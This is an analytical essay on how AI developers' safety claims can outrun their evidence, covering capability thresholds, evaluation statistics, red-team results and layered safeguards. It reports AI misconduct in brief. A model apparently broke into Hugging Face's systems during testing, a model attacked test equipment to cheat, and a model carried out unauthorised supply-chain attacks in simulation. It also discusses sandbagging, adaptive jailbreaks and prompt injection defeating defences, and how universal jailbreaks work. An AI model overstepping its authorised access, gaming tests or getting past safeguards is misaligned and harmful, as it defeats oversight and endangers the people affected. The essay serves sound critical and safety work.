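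The measures Anthropic recommends to developers can differ a lot from those it plans to take itself. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past safeguards or misuse stolen models. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. A reader who mistook the recommendation for a commitment would think Anthropic had promised much more than it has.

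Anthropic requires itself to report absolute risk, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution, the marginal risk, is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. These rules make it easier to see when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, but they do not limit how much total risk it can accept on that basis.

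In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" people produce them. The current one applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet it, a model must enable a well-funded team to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts.

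A model might let a team with such a specialist finish a weapon in one year instead of three. That is significant help, but the model has not replaced the specialist. It could therefore be above the old threshold but below the new one, even though it is as dangerous as before.

Anthropic's change log gives one reason for the revision, "to better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold is more specific about the team, the task and the comparison, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It also gives some of the reasoning, describing scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing such weapons. If that is right, testing whether a model removes the barrier is more relevant than testing whether it helps in some way. But help that falls short of replacing an expert can still make an attack more likely. Anthropic could show how much the change matters by reporting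 whether each model crosses the old and new thresholds.

A developer can also delete a threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI left them out of the final version, published in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. Google's framework has a milder provision, which allows Google to change an alert threshold as part of its response when a model sets off the alert but Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and that the model is far from the critical level.

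In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. That may well be correct, but the claim that a model meets the standard covered fewer attackers after the change than before it.

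OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed other remedies. Google's framework still has a critical level for harmful manipulation. A finding by Google that the remaining risk is acceptable therefore covers a danger that OpenAI's does not.

Scope can also depend on where a model is running. For misuse, Google requires the residual risk to be acceptable only when it releases a model outside the company. For misalignment, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, but it doesn't cover further development. Models can do damage before either rule would apply. Constantin reported that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the model.

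## Claims that a model cannot do the dangerous thing

A rule-out claim is a claim that tests show a model is below a capability threshold. If it is correct, the developer has little need for safeguards against that danger, which is why Google does not assess residual risk for a model below every threshold. But there may be little else to prevent harm if the claim is wrong. In the summary of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed only "ongoing capabilities monitoring" as a mitigation against novel chemical and biological weapons. The company can use monitoring to detect that a model has become dangerous, but monitoring does not stop anyone from using the model. Claude Opus 4.6 also had filters meant for known weapons, which might have caught some requests, but the "low" rating rested mainly on Anthropic's judgment that the model could not yet help a well-resourced team build a new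 kind of weapon.

### What a failed test can show

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model cannot take over a company's computer network. It picks an easier task that anyone capable of taking over a network could do, such as breaking into one badly defended machine, and gives the model every chance to succeed. If the model fails, the developer can argue that it could not take over the network either. A success would show much less, because plenty of people who can break into one machine could not take over a network.

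Anthropic wrote that hacking exercises in which the solver must exploit a flaw in a program were "effective rule-out evaluations", because models without these skills were unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to be much help to an expert. Zach Stein-Perlman quotes the passage in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, his June 2025 critique for AI Lab Watch.

The argument doesn't hold if a dangerous model could fail the exercise, or if this model would have passed with better tools or more attempts. It also needs a defined failing score, preferably one the developer chose before seeing the model's result.

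### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability during a test. A model may fail because it lacks a tool, stops too early or puts the right answer in the wrong format. Criminals can fix such problems, so a score that includes these failures understates what the model could do for a criminal.

Stein-Perlman reports that Meta tested one of its models for hacking ability and concluded that it lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion turned out to be correct, but its tests did not justify it.

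Anthropic's results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, raise a similar doubt. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, but METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman allows that there may be a good reason for that, but complains that Anthropic did not give one.

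Developers also have to choose how many attempts to count. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, one attempt will usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic previously planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because somebody could probably make such a model succeed far more often. It later gave models a single attempt at AI research tasks, as OpenAI did. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 with several attempts allowed.

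Giving a model more attempts suits a task such as writing code, where the user can run each version and keep the one that works. It is not always the fairer test, because someone who cannot tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one gains less from having ten of them.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools and extra attempts would not correct for this. The February report discusses sandbagging in its section on sabotage. Part of Anthropic's case there is that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to carry out long software tasks or to reason without writing out its reasoning.

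### Scores without a failing mark

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in June 2025 was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. OpenAI called one test nearly saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. These results could not rule out a dangerous ability, and OpenAI did not say what result would have shown one.

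Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. The company published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it was stronger.

In hacking tests, Claude Opus 4 solved the only easy network exercise and one of three medium ones. Three exercises are too few to estimate its success rate on medium ones precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 91%. Stein-Perlman thought Google had a stronger case than some other companies because its models' hacking scores were low enough to suggest that they were safe, although Google had not said what score would worry it.

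A developer can also omit an earlier judgment that a test is saturated. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered one biology test saturated and "no longer" a valid way to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, when Anthropic released the Claude 4 models a few months later, it reported that they were below the threshold on that test and did not mention that it had called the test saturated.

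OpenAI no longer argues that its best model is incapable of dangerous hacking, and instead based its defense of releasing GPT-6 Astra on its safeguards. Anthropic's recent system cards include estimates of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which readers can compare with a limit in its policy, a doubling of the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. Having both an estimate and a limit partly addresses the complaint that nobody knew what result would change the verdict.

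Saturation has got worse. By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of their ability to work alone. In August, its best task-based tests for automated research were saturated too, according to a blogger's reading of the company's risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

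### Evidence from a different model

Developers sometimes support a claim about one model with facts about another. In 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need the company's stronger safeguards against biological weapons, but that Claude Sonnet 4 was not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objected that Sonnet 4 could still be dangerous. For example, if models become dangerous at a score of 60 and Opus 4 scores 90, Sonnet 4 would be dangerous with a score of 75.

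If a developer has good evidence that its strongest model lacks an ability, a model that is weaker in the relevant field probably lacks it too. The February report used this reasoning to extend its conclusion about automated research from Opus 4.6 to less capable Anthropic models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable than Opus 4.6.

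Evidence can also come from a different field than the one the claim covers. Anthropic was concerned about models automating research in any dangerous domain, but it examined only AI research, which it understood best and treated as an early proxy for the others. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of model and expert performance in each science, because a model could conceivably automate part of biology before it automated AI research.

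### A trial that straddled the threshold

Other tests measure uplift, the extra help that a model gives people. In a trial of bioweapons planning that Anthropic described in February 2026, people with the model scored 63% ± 13%, while a control group without it scored 25%. The threshold was a 2.8-fold improvement, which would have required a score of 70% (2.8 × 25%).

| Helped group's score | Improvement over the controls | Against the 2.8 threshold |
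|---|---|---|
| 50% (lower end) | 2.00 times | Below |
| 63% (point estimate) | 2.52 times | Below |
| 76% (upper end) | 3.04 times | Above |

A developer could truthfully report that the result fell below the threshold, but not that the trial ruled out a 2.8-fold improvement, because part of the range is above that.

How much doubt remains depends on what "± 13%" means. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the chance that the true score is above 70% is roughly one in seven, assuming errors follow a bell curve. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 37% to 89%, and the chance is about three in ten. If it describes how much individual participants differed, the average is more certain than either reading suggests, and how much more depends on the number of participants.

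These calculations treat the controls' 25% as exact, but it is also an estimate. If the controls had scored 22%, the same 63% would have been a 2.86-fold improvement, which is over the threshold. A threshold written as a ratio also becomes impossible to reach if the controls do well enough, since the helped group would have needed 112% if the controls had scored 40%.

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. This was the right reading of the trial, because a range that spans the threshold cannot support a claim that the model is below it. The decision also meant that Anthropic did not need to settle whether the model was below the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid those safeguards would have had a reason to quote the 2.52 and leave out the range.

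### Sixteen employees and a "very low" risk

Anthropic had no trial of this kind for automated research, and it had few tests that were still informative. Its February rating of "very low" depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR accepted the rating but found it badly supported.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Employees were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model act on its own. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%. The results would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting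 people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported in the model's system card that they had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The February report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the report's statement inaccurate. Fifteen participants had put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one had not given an answer.

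Asking people to clarify a surprising answer is reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk. Nobody checked whether any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR, which saw summaries of the exchanges, found no sign of strong pressure and considered this a minor issue.

The wording may have encouraged low answers too. Anthropic named the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level at stake, and began it by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. In the table with the central question, Anthropic asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. In the report, Anthropic left the word "modest" out of its description of the improvements to the model's scaffolding, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

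METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately even if the wording were neutral. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their own work.

METR judged each major claim on three criteria. "Information" is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, "rigour" is whether the reasoning supports the claim, and "agreement" is whether METR believes the claim after considering all the evidence, including evidence from elsewhere. The table paraphrases the claims.

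| Claim | Information | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not applicable | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
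| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Not applicable | Sufficient | Agree |

With a single grade, METR would have had to choose between endorsing a weak argument and rejecting a conclusion it believed.

METR gave the "sufficient" marks for information in an updated version of its review, on the assumption that Anthropic will correct the sentence about the survey. In its original review, METR counted that sentence as a significant issue. It recommends the original version to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

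METR was uncertain only about inferring risk from a model's ability, since AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. For example, a model might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose what to study.

Anthropic's wording varied in strength as well. The body of the report describes Opus 4.6 as "not at (or very close to)" full automation and calls the risk "low for the time being", while the summary describes the model as "far from" full automation and the risk as "very low". A model that is not very close to a threshold isn't necessarily far from it, so anyone who read only the summary got a stronger claim than the one in the body.

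### From "not yet" to "met"

By August the question had moved from whether a model could replace researchers to how much AI was speeding them up. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of the pace of progress as one way to reach its threshold for automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

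Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

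No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 and is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that the true figure is 2 or more is about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, though evidently not to a level the company considered implausible. A reader of the public report would have thought the threshold was still some distance off. By leaving out the sentence about exceeding it, Anthropic made a firmer claim than its evidence allowed, even if the claim was true.

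METR published its findings on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the end of the period covered, was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's objection was therefore mainly that the public wording hid how close the judgement was.

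A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), updated the estimate. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks, and it had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how far that evidence should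 narrow the range.

METR's comparison also differed slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI was much help, but progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

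Employees' impressions were again a poor guide. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It doesn't contradict a doubling of progress, though, because better models come from more computing power as well as better methods. If growth in computing power used to supply a third of the progress and does not speed up, the contribution from better methods has to grow r times as fast, where

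1/3 + (2/3) × r = 2, so r = 2.5

If computing power supplied half, r is 3. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally, so the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. If methods improve 2 to 3 times faster, labour must speed up 4 to 9 times. She adds that easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which might raise the figure to about 10. This is a simple model with uncertain inputs, but it explains why Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity.

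Anthropic changed its own account during the same weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, it declared the threshold met. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

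Anthropic said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It wrote that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Benchmark scores start to rise faster only after researchers have done the work that produced the better models, so a company that waited for the trend to change would recognise the acceleration late. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows the company to act before then.

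In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But as Zinner points out, the filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, and the company had METR withhold its forecasts. Readers could dispute the August figure, but they have no figure for November. Still, wrongly declaring that a threshold has been met is likely to do the public less harm than wrongly assuring them that it has not.

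## Claims that safeguards withstand attack

When the case for releasing a model depends on its safeguards, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, the evidence usually comes from red teaming, in which people or programs try to get past the safeguards. Researchers call a successful trick a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the dangerous requests in a field, so someone who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

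### What a clean record supports

Suppose a developer tries 300 attacks on a filter and the filter stops them all. If the filter fails against a fraction p of attacks, and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attacks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

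For large n this bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 attacks the bound is 1%, so the developer cannot rule out that the filter fails once in every hundred attacks.

Criminals can also try more than once. Against a filter that fails 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100).

| Attacks stopped, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
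|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the developer needs other evidence to say so. The attacks also have to differ from one another, because 300 rewordings of the same ten attacks are closer to ten trials than to 300.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some results by number of attempts. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on Astra. Averaged across scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. OpenAI could have described the same result as 99.4% resistance, which sounds much safer. In OpenAI's own tests of injections hidden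 in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of at least one success.

A clean test result also covers only the situations tested. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises that included a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the test equipment. Astra never tried it, whereas Sol did in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI warns in the card that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Later that month, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be correct because the institute tested the model in a different situation.

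### Attackers who learn

The bound holds only if future attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones, but attackers see what the filter blocks, change their approach, and share whatever works. Once somebody finds a working jailbreak, the next attempt's chance of success can jump from nearly zero to nearly one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Researchers usually test such defences against either a fixed list of old attacks or general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used far more computing power and adapted their attacks to each defence, and they got past most of the defences more than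 90% of the time.

Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on the user's instructions when it reads text from outsiders. Nasr and colleagues found that a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Testing thousands more fixed attacks would have tightened the statistical bound on the success rate without revealing this weakness. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario, including ones where all the fixed attacks had failed.

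The study is limited as evidence about commercial products because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, while companies combine several. They also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. The original near-zero figures may well have been accurate for the original tests, but using them to argue that a defence would withstand a determined attacker was an overclaim.

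*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with four families of automated attack across 7,826 harmful requests and used three other models to check each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, including nearly all of those that disguised the request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted over repeated attempts.

OpenAI tested Astra against both a fixed set of prompts and adaptive attackers. It built the fixed set from prompts designed to break earlier models, so Astra's lead over those models on that set partly reflects the choice of prompts. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker program it had kept out of training. A separate test was closer to what a criminal would do, because attackers could respond to Astra's answers and OpenAI counted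 Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt in a given budget.

### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described two classifiers that Anthropic built as safeguards. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution.

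Anthropic first invited outside testers to attack a prototype, and then held a public challenge.

| | Invited testers | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days in February 2025 |
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One, plus a borderline case |

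For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions, where an answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. When Anthropic required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful tester answered six questions across all their reports.

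But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours of human testing and the low refusal rate therefore belong to different systems. Sharma and colleagues distinguish the two systems, but a reader who remembered only the headline figures could credit one system with both results.

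Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in which nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody had gotten through all eight questions. Anyone who treated each chat as an independent trial would have calculated a tiny failure rate from that result, even though participants had been learning from their failed attempts throughout.

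The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. But a real attacker could have more time than the participants and a stronger motive than prize money. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the invited testers, who were paid for answers with half the detail, might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives.

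Anthropic warned in its announcement on the day the challenge opened that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak", and the result was consistent with that. The paper also includes a stronger claim, that the results indicate the approach "effectively defends against universal jailbreaks". This goes further than the first test could support, because the test showed only that this group of testers, with this much time and money, had not found a universal jailbreak for these ten questions.

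### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely depend on a single safeguard. Sharma and colleagues compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, since an attack gets through only where the holes line up. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.6 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse.

Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses are attacks that all three layers miss for the same reason, perhaps because they were trained on the same examples. Those attacks make up 1% of the total. Adding the few that get past all three by coincidence brings the figure to about 1.07%, more than ten times the original estimate.

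A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help. A calculation that assumes the layers fail independently would put the failure rate at 0.01%, but the true rate would still be about 1%. Attackers would also look for the shared weakness, so a growing share of attempts would target it. Both figures assume that every layer is running and, if one layer is a user's approval, that the user reads the request.

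For biological misuse, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This should make shared failures less common, but only a test can show how common they still are. The most direct way to find out is to run the same attacks on the complete system. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of prompts from their invited testers:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
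|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The last figure already includes any overlap between the layers, so it doesn't require assuming that they are independent. But it applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Even without safeguards, most of the prompts did not produce a sufficiently harmful answer, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid being blocked.

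The assumption of independence also affects estimates of how much a safeguard would hinder a weapons project. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If a project needed detailed answers for all ten steps, the chance of success would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But someone with a universal jailbreak could get all ten answers the same way. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that treating the steps as independent is a simplification, and call the model illustrative.

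Layers can also fail because of the software that connects them. One report from the invited testers at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens, or short pieces of text, reach the user. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

### The Therac-25 and a factor of 100,000

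Accidents with a radiotherapy machine in the 1980s show how a precise number can cover the wrong failure. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far more powerful electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong place when the powerful beam came on, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

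In July 1985 a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. AECL changed how the machine checked that position and told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate indicated an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

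That figure came from an analysis of the suspected problem, but AECL admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Even if the calculation was right about the switches, it could not support a claim about overdoses from other causes. Leveson and Turner thought the claim seemed exaggerated.

Leveson and Turner report that AECL modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985, and that a patient there suffered an overdose in December. When the hospital asked about her injuries, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them. One reason it gave was that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although two overdoses had already occurred elsewhere. Two more overdoses followed in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, and another in Yakima in January 1987. Three of the four patients overdosed after the modification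 died from complications.

Investigators traced the Tyler accidents to a software error that occurred when an operator edited the treatment settings quickly. A different software error caused the 1987 overdose. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded any remaining programming errors, on the assumption that testing had already reduced them. It still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

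The older Therac-20 contained a similar software error, but separate hardware prevented it from overdosing patients. This hardware was an effective second layer because a programming mistake could not disable it. AECL left much of it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

People can also get past safeguards without trying to. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, described "a stack of layered safeguards" for vulnerable users. The company acknowledged in the same post that these safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but eventually give an answer that the safeguards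 should have prevented.

OpenAI also disclosed that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was. Both layers could plausibly fail in the same conversation if the danger built up slowly and no single message looked alarming.

OpenAI's usual tests were poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI explains in the Astra card that its standard evaluations check whether the model's final response breaks the rules. Its earlier tests of longer exchanges used fixed dialogues, so a slightly bad answer could not influence what the user wrote next. A high score on such a test is good evidence about one reply in a prepared conversation, but weak evidence about a reply late in a long conversation with a real ChatGPT user. A developer that used the score to claim its safeguards worked for all conversations would be overclaiming.

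In October 2025, OpenAI published results from new tests comparing the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the 3 October update. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. OpenAI also reported that the new model was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

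For Astra, OpenAI simulates a user who reacts to the model's answers, and it grades every reply. It reports the share of replies that were safe, not the share of conversations that were safe throughout. If 99% of replies are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. If failures cluster, most users will see none and a few will see many. Readers could tell these cases apart if OpenAI also reported the share of conversations that were safe throughout.

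OpenAI has since given its models summaries of safety concerns from earlier in a conversation or from previous conversations. It reports that the summaries improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, but it still calls recognising risks that emerge over time a difficult, long-term challenge.

### How long safeguards last against experts

If a safeguard will eventually fail, it is useful to measure how much work it takes to break. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. But the work required had grown for some models and kinds of request. For biological misuse, an expert needed 40 times as long to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture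 yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

A model's safeguards can resist attack well in one area and poorly in another. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies attributed improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, not to models becoming more capable. A developer that reported only the five-hour figure would be accurate about biology, but readers might assume the model was equally resistant on other subjects.

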